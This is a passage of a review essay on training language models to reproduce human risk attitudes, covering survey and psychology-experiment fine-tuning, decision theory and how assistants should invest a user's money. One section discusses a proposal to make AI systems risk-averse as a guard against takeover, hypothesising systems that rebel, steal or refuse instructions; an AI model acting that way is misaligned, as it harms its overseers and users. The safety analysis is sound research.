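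Training minimised the KL divergence from the group's shares to the model's forecast. This divergence equals the average log penalty minus a constant, so it is also lowest when the forecast matches the shares exactly.

The researchers tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, for the forecast to match the share of people who chose each answer. Forecasting "very likely" when most people said "somewhat likely" is therefore a smaller error than forecasting "very unlikely".

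| Model | Pew, before training | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, tuned | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
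| Second sample of the same people | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Training reduced the base models' distances by roughly a third or more on both surveys. The best model was still about three times as far from the human shares as a second sample of respondents would be. More data should reduce the distance further, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as many examples would lower Mistral's distance from 0.096 to about 0.07.

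One of their comparisons is directly relevant to preference data, which usually reduce a judgement to "chosen" and "rejected". They trained one copy of base Llama-2-7B on only the most popular answer in each group, and another on the share of each group that chose each answer. On the Pew questions, the first copy's distance was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 before training, while the second reached 0.106. Both copies learned from the same questions and groups, so most of the gain came from keeping minority answers in the data. Training on individual answers instead of shares, with each answer repeated in proportion to its popularity, up to 100 copies per question, worked almost as well, at 0.107.

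Before this training, the chat model, which Meta had tuned on instructions and with RLHF, matched people's answers less closely than giving every answer equal probability would have. It tended to put most of its probability on one letter, such as "A". This reflects the answer format more than the content of the answers, and it fits the SimBench finding that tuned models forecast much better when they state percentages. The gap before training therefore makes the model's loss of knowledge about people look larger than it was.

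After training on survey shares, the chat model did almost as well as the base model on the Pew questions (0.109 against 0.106, where lower is better) but clearly worse on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121). The training reversed most of the damage to the chat model's answer probabilities, but the earlier tuning seems to have left it less able to generalise to a different survey. The comparison covers only one pair of models and can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of instruction tuning.

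The researchers did not test general ability or helpfulness, so their results do not show whether a chat model that has relearned how to spread its probability over survey answers has become worse at answering ordinary requests.

### Psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used a much broader record of behaviour. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices in tasks that included decision-making, memory and learning. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts to produce Centaur. The training text included each participant's whole session, but the log penalty applied only to the participant's responses, so Centaur was not trained to write experimental instructions.

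The researchers kept all of the original model's parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of its size. They measured the average log penalty on choices that Centaur had not seen, where lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
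| Learning task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A penalty of 0.44 means that participants' actual choices were given a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama's penalty of 0.58. The average gain is modest, but training improved the predictions in every experiment, and Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one.

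Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through some experiments on its own, feeding its choices back into the prompt. This is a harder test than predicting a participant's next choice, because the model can't copy a participant's habits from the transcript. In a task with two options and uncertain rewards, Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78, with almost identical standard deviations of 2.89 and 2.90. In another task, people ranged from those who planned ahead to those who repeated whatever had just been rewarded, and Centaur's simulated players covered the same range. At least in these tasks, the training preserved differences between people as well as their average behaviour.

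*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging a fine-tuned model's performance in experiments requires carefully examining its training data. Two of Centaur's tests on new tasks are fairly close to its training data. One replaced the spaceships in the cover story with magic carpets but kept the underlying task. The other was a learning task with three options, and the training data contained tasks with two options and with more than three, though no learning task with exactly three. Logical reasoning is a more convincing test because the researchers deliberately excluded it from training, and Centaur still improved on Llama there.

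Zhu and colleagues object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it, so they trained their own model to write out its reasoning. The objection matters a great deal for psychology but less for whether training can preserve the spread of human choices, since a model can reproduce a 70/30 split without arriving at it the way people do. However, a model that reaches the right split through a different process from people's is more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations.

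Centaur is the only one of the three models with reported tests of general ability. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable or improved. This is encouraging, but Centaur was trained from a base model, so the tests can't show how the same training would affect an assistant's helpfulness.

### From prediction to advice

With suitable data and a suitable objective, even small language models learn much of human disagreement, including models that have already had preference tuning. These results make it unlikely that language models are unable to represent it.

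But all three studies trained models to predict or imitate people, and none then tested what the model itself would choose. Qwen could learn to forecast that 70% of people will take the $40 and still recommend the gamble to every user. The researchers also did not apply preference tuning afterwards, which a developer would probably want to do before releasing such a model. After that tuning, the model might still be able to predict people's choices even if its own answers became one-sided again.

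The studies also do not show how much of the gap between models and people comes from idealised judgements rather than from the preference-tuning objective. Separating the two effects would require a group of people who both choose between gambles and rate advice about the same gambles. Researchers could train one copy of a model to match the group's choices and another to match its ratings, then train two more copies with the standard preference objective. If people rate advice by the same standard they use to choose, the first two copies would agree with each other, and only the preference objective would remove the spread.

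### Matching a population and matching a person

A model that reproduces the shares of a population can still be wrong about most of the people in it. Suppose that the hundred people in the running example are consistent, so that 70 always take the $40 and 30 always gamble. Four models choose on behalf of each person:

| Model | People for whom it takes the $40 | People whose own choice it matches |
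|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random, with a 70% chance of the $40 | 70 on average | 58 on average |
| Always takes the $40 | 100 | 70 |
| Gambles for 30 of the cautious people and takes the $40 for everyone else | 70 | 40 |
| Knows what each person prefers | 70 | 100 |

The model that gambles for 30 cautious people matches the population's overall split exactly but makes the wrong choice for 60 people. Always taking the $40 removes the spread of choices, yet it suits more people than choosing at random in the right proportions. The distinction between matching the population and matching individuals disappears if everyone wavers and takes the $40 on 70% of occasions, because the population's shares then describe each person too.

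Training on choices13k teaches a model about the population as a whole, whereas the survey training teaches it about specific groups. The survey training also improved forecasts for groups absent from the training data. For Llama-2-7B, it closed an average of 43% of the gap between the original forecasts and a second human sample for those groups, compared with 47% for the groups in the training data. However, even a perfect forecast for a group does not capture the differences between its members.

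Centaur comes closest to matching individuals, because its prompt contains everything the participant has done so far. If someone has turned down nine similar gambles, a good forecast of the chance that she will turn down the tenth is well above 70%. The transcripts generally lack details such as age and personality, which Binz and colleagues hope to add.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* uses 400 invented personas that have descriptions but no recorded choices. When the researchers asked two tuned models to classify each persona's attitude to risk, Llama-3-8B-Instruct classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the figures were 90% and 16%. Earlier researchers also found that women are more risk-averse on average, but these classifications show little variation among women.

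On a harder task, the differences between personas vanished. The models compared gambles with a series of sure amounts on behalf of each persona, and the researchers used the points at which they switched to estimate how the persona valued money:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ · (−x)^β for losses

α and β control how quickly the value of larger sums grows, and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. Llama's average α was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women, although the model had classified the two groups very differently. Its λ was about 0.5, so losses counted about half as much as gains, the reverse of human loss aversion.

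For OLMo, all three numbers were close to 1, which means that it valued each dollar almost at face value, whatever the persona. This looks like the expected-value maximiser that critics of preference tuning have in mind, but OLMo may have been following a strong hint in the prompt. The example prompt states the gamble's expected value just before listing the sure amounts, so the model only had to compare two numbers.

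The published version of *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* introduces the Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's answers show a suitable level of risk aversion for each persona. It also reports that DPO can improve the parameters related to losses, which is a narrower claim than saying that DPO makes models match individuals better in general.

For the DPO training in the preprint, the researchers labelled each persona as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse, using the same language-model classification as before. They then paired a statement that fitted the label with one that did not. For a risk-seeking persona, the preferred statement might be that risky bets are thrilling, and the rejected one that safer options are better. The model therefore learned to match a language model's guesses about invented people. If those guesses exaggerate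 the difference between men and women, successful training will carry the exaggeration into the model's financial decisions. The preprint's three studies all concern risk preferences, so they don't show what the models lost in other respects.

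## Whether an assistant should choose as people do

A developer who can train a model to match people's choices still has to decide how an assistant should choose when a user hands it a decision. The assistant could copy the user's attitude to risk, or the attitude she would have after correcting her mistakes. It could also follow one rule for everyone, such as maximising expected value.

### Proxies and tools

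*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two roles for an AI system that acts on someone's behalf. A proxy represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. An assistant that sends emails in a user's name is most naturally a proxy, because other people will treat its decisions as hers. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developer sets or tightly limits. Users choose from a menu of such tools after seeing how each has performed, much as employees choose from the short list of funds in an American workplace retirement plan.

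Whether an assistant should be a tool or a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a risky bet without telling her, and it leaves her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If she was cautious only as a way of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed her even though the bet paid off. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the first view favours tools and the second favours proxies. The same person could hold the first view about restaurant bookings and the second about her pension.

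They lean towards tools rather than proxies that copy each user's attitude to risk. A proxy would copy the attitudes of reckless users too, and its developer would share responsibility for any harm that resulted. Good data on one person's attitude to risk is also hard to get.

A tool still needs a default attitude to risk for users its developer knows nothing about. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes assuming that a person has the most cautious reasonable attitude unless we know otherwise. In her example, a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to stop for repairs and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule accounts for the harm of a loss but not of a missed gain. In the running example, an assistant following it would take the sure $40 for all hundred people, and the 30 who would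 rather gamble would each get $10 less on average.

### Which preferences to copy

The developer of a proxy has to decide what counts as the user's preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a user's stated preferences, which she reports, from her revealed preferences, which best explain what she does. Her deep preferences are the ones that would best satisfy her underlying values and commitments. A commuter might tell a self-driving car to hurry, and break the speed limit when she drives herself, but care far more about arriving unhurt. Deep preferences may be the best target, but they are the hardest to discover.

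Economists often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between hypothetical lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against calibrating an assistant this way, partly because of a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that compared hypothetical payoffs with real ones. People were more cautious overall when the money was real, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only with real money. A model trained on people's hypothetical choices would therefore tend to take more risk than those people would with their own money. In a later review, Holt and Laury found that different lottery methods identified different people as the most cautious.

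A record of what someone has done with her own money is a better measure, especially if the assistant will face the same kind of decision. But such records can mislead, because a user who keeps all her savings in cash may be very cautious or may never have got round to opening an investment account.

Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks also works fairly well. In a German survey of about 22,000 people, answers to questions of this kind predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. A single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation in attitudes across areas such as driving, health and money, so someone can still be relaxed about catching flights but careful with her pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using each user's answer to place her in one of five broad categories, then adjusting separately in each area as the assistant sees what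 she does.

These results also limit how useful lottery datasets are as training targets. A model that matched the share of people choosing each gamble in choices13k might still handle people's savings quite differently from how they would themselves.

Liu and colleagues propose training one model to simulate what people do and another to meet what people expect. Only the first would keep human habits such as settling for a worse answer to save effort. With separate models, no single set of answers has to both reproduce a 70/30 split and give good advice. But expectations are an ambiguous standard for an assistant. People expect strangers to be closer to risk-neutral than they themselves are, yet a user may well expect her adviser to respect her caution. A good adviser also needs to predict behaviour, such as whether a client is likely to sell everything when the market falls.

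### Correcting people's mistakes

The case for training on idealised judgements is strongest where people would agree that they had made a mistake. Someone who turns down the gamble because she thinks it pays $30 on average would want to know that it pays $50. People often ask for help because they expect the helper to do better than they would, and an assistant that made the same arithmetic errors would not help them.

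Mistakes can also come from looking at decisions one at a time. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investor who always picks the safe option. Over a working life, she will almost certainly earn much less than she would have with a mixture of investments, although running short of money in retirement may be what she fears. An assistant trained on her ratings of each investment will learn to make only safe bets, which is too cautious for her own long-term aims.

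Economists who study such mistakes often try to work out what people would choose without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticise this approach, arguing that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell and assumes that removing the errors would uncover consistent preferences. Their main example is a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on which is displayed more prominently. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still want whichever food is more prominent. His changing choice need not involve any mistake in reasoning, so there may be no hidden preference for an adviser to recover.

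Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem shows how this applies to risk. Participants chose between two programmes for an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When it described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Someone who gives both answers would probably admit that they conflict, but noticing the conflict does not tell her whether she is really cautious or willing to gamble.

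The critique allows an assistant to correct facts and arithmetic, because the user can check and accept those corrections. It applies much more strongly to treating caution itself as an error. The 70 people who take the $40 after seeing both averages have made no visible mistake, and a developer who trains the assistant to overrule them replaces their attitude to risk with another.

### When expected value is good advice

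Diminishing marginal utility justifies less caution about small sums than the earlier example suggests. The gamble is worth only $25 when square-root utility is applied to the prize alone. But if the chooser already has $10,000 and her utility is the square root of her total wealth, the gamble is worth about $49.94 to her, almost its full expected value, so she should turn down the $40.

The advice changes if all the prizes are 1,000 times larger. The same person now chooses between a sure $40,000 and a 50% chance of $100,000. The gamble is worth about $36,600 to her, so she should take the sure sum. Expected value is therefore close to the right rule for her when the stakes are small compared with what she owns, but it can be badly wrong for decisions that would change her life.

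Repetition is another reason to follow expected value. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 per toss, and the chance of losing money overall falls from 50% for one toss to about 7% for a hundred. An assistant that makes many small decisions for the same user can therefore reasonably follow expected value.

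If a million users each face one large gamble, their average result will be close to the expected value. That may please the developer, but the winners do not compensate the losers.

### The Allais choices

Expected utility allows for caution, but many people's choices violate it as well. The economist Maurice Allais demonstrated this in 1953 with two pairs of options, A against B and C against D. We can describe them as prizes in a draw with 100 equally likely tickets:

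| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million | $1.39 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | $0.11 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing | $0.5 million |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. To see why no utility function fits this pattern, let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of k. Preferring A to B means that

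1 > 0.89 + 0.10k, so k < 1.1

Preferring D to C means that

0.10k > 0.11, so k > 1.1

The two conditions contradict each other, whatever the person thinks money is worth.

Defenders of expected utility reply that the common pattern is a mistake because it violates the independence axiom. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she picks, so they give her no reason to prefer either. If we cover that column, the choice between A and B looks identical to the choice between C and D.

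Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, made the common choices himself when he first saw a version of the problem. After listing what each lottery ticket would pay under each option, he decided that preferring D had been a mistake and switched to C. With the amounts in the table, that switch gives up an option worth $500,000 on average for one worth $110,000, so his correction made him more consistent but moved him away from expected value. Someone else could become consistent by keeping D and switching from A to B, because the axioms rule out the combination of A and D but don't determine which choice to change.

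### Buchak's alternative

Buchak argues that the common pattern can be rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, people can value the outcomes equally and still differ in how much weight they give to the worst ones. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The value of a gamble is

u(x₁) + r(p₂) · (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃) · (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂, and p₃ the probability of getting at least x₃. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's working example for a cautious person is r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight on every uncertain improvement.

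Suppose utility is the square root of the prize in millions of dollars, so that $5 million has a utility of about 2.24. Option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1.24, or about 0.992, so A is slightly better. Option C is worth 0.11², or about 0.012, and D is worth 0.1² × 2.24, or about 0.022, so D is better. A utility function alone could not produce this pattern.

The theory can lead a person to abandon her own plan when decisions come in stages. Suppose this person plans to take A, then learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If she can still change her mind, she now faces a choice between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2.24, about 1.85, against 1 for the sure sum, so she switches. She ends up with option B, which she originally thought was worse, and she would have paid a little in advance to prevent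 the switch. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem. A person or an assistant can also avoid it by sticking to the original plan, but then has to pass up an option that looks better at the time.

Buchak's theory does not fully describe how people choose either. With r(p) = p², it cannot produce the certainty effect in the earlier choices between $3,000 and $4,000, because squaring gives the $4,000 prize 64% of the weight of the $3,000 prize in both pairs. The preference therefore stays the same, though other shapes of r could make it reverse between the pairs. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from the wider evidence that no single theory describes everyone, or even one person in all situations, and they recommend against training an assistant as if one theory were true.

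### Making AI systems cautious on purpose

Safety is another reason, besides users' preferences, to give an AI system a particular attitude to risk. Forethought proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about the resources they themselves control, to protect against systems that turn out to have goals their developers did not intend.

Suppose such a system believes that it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and none of getting anything if the rebellion fails. If it cares about the average amount of resources it gets, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought recommends aiming instead for the utility function

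u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets its caution. This utility never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. With α = 0.01, a 51% chance of being paid $394 is better than a 50% chance of the whole universe. Spread over time, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

The same system values the half-chance of $100 at about $38, so it narrowly prefers the sure $40. Unlike the person with $10,000, it does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. It would swap a half-chance of ruling the universe for a slightly better chance of $394. Few people would do that, so this is not a human attitude to risk, and it is also very far from maximising expected value.

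Forethought admits that these preferences look unwise but argues that a capable system would have little reason to abandon them. The preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The argument from repetition doesn't affect them, because a system with this utility function that refuses one bet will also refuse a hundred independent copies of it. Developers can check the training judgements by calculation, which is much easier than judging whether a complicated piece of work followed instructions. Developers also don't need to achieve an exact value of α. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, which could still be worth paying to a very capable system.

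The proposal has several problems, many of which Forethought discusses. A system that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed will still rebel. One that is too cautious may steal a small sum it is nearly sure to get instead of working for a larger but less certain payment. If it cares about human welfare, it may refuse instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even when the benefits are large. Training for caution could also produce unwanted traits, such as timidity.

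The hardest problem is that developers can only train on small gambles, while the protection has to work when the stakes are enormous. Forethought reports that in initial experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training models on a written description of their character could make them risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. It tested only Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough to buy a system's cooperation, the purpose of the proposal. Neither result can show what a model would do with a real opportunity to take over.

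### Investing a user's savings

Suppose a user asks an assistant to invest $10,000 for a year. A savings account would turn it into $10,500 for certain. A fund would turn it into either $14,000 or $8,000, with equal probability. (These figures are invented.) The table shows the sure amount that is equal in value to the fund under each rule.

| Rule | Value of the fund | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $11,000 | fund |
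| Expected utility, square root of the final balance | about $10,790 | fund |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p², with each dollar worth the same | $9,500 | account |
| Forethought's utility function, α = 0.01 | about $8,070 | account |

Under both the square-root rule and Buchak's rule, the half-chance of $100 is worth $25 if we count only the prize, but the two rules give different answers here. An assistant that asked the user only the $40 question could not determine which rule described her or where to put her money.

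A proxy would look at what she has done with her savings before. If she has held shares for years, through several falls in price, the proxy would probably choose the fund, even if she describes herself as cautious. If it followed her stated preferences instead, it might choose the account. Her deep preferences depend on what the money is for. The fund is a poor choice if she needs $9,000 for rent next year, and a much better one if she is saving for a retirement 30 years away.

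A tool would offer her a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from the American broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for $10,000 invested in 1970 and held for more than four decades:

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

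The menu contains no all-stock portfolio, so the broker has already ruled out some attitudes to risk. Within those limits, the user chooses for herself and can see how much she might lose. A model of human behaviour of the kind Liu and colleagues propose would help an adviser here. If it predicts that she would sell after a 44% fall, she is unlikely to earn the aggressive portfolio's long-run return, and the moderate one may leave her richer.

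Forethought's proposal does not settle which portfolio to choose, because it concerns the system's own resources. Left to apply its own attitude to her savings, the system would pick the account. But its owner can pay it in a way that makes it act differently, much as hedge funds design bonuses to make cautious traders take more risk. Suppose the payment x depends on the user's final balance so that

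1 − exp(−0.01x) = balance / $20,000

The system then receives about $120 if the balance is $14,000, $51 if it is $8,000 and $74 if it is $10,500. Its expected utility is 0.55 from the fund and 0.525 from the account, so it chooses the fund. A different payment formula would make it as cautious with her money as she is. But whoever chooses the formula has to make the same decision about her attitude to risk as the developer of a proxy or a tool.
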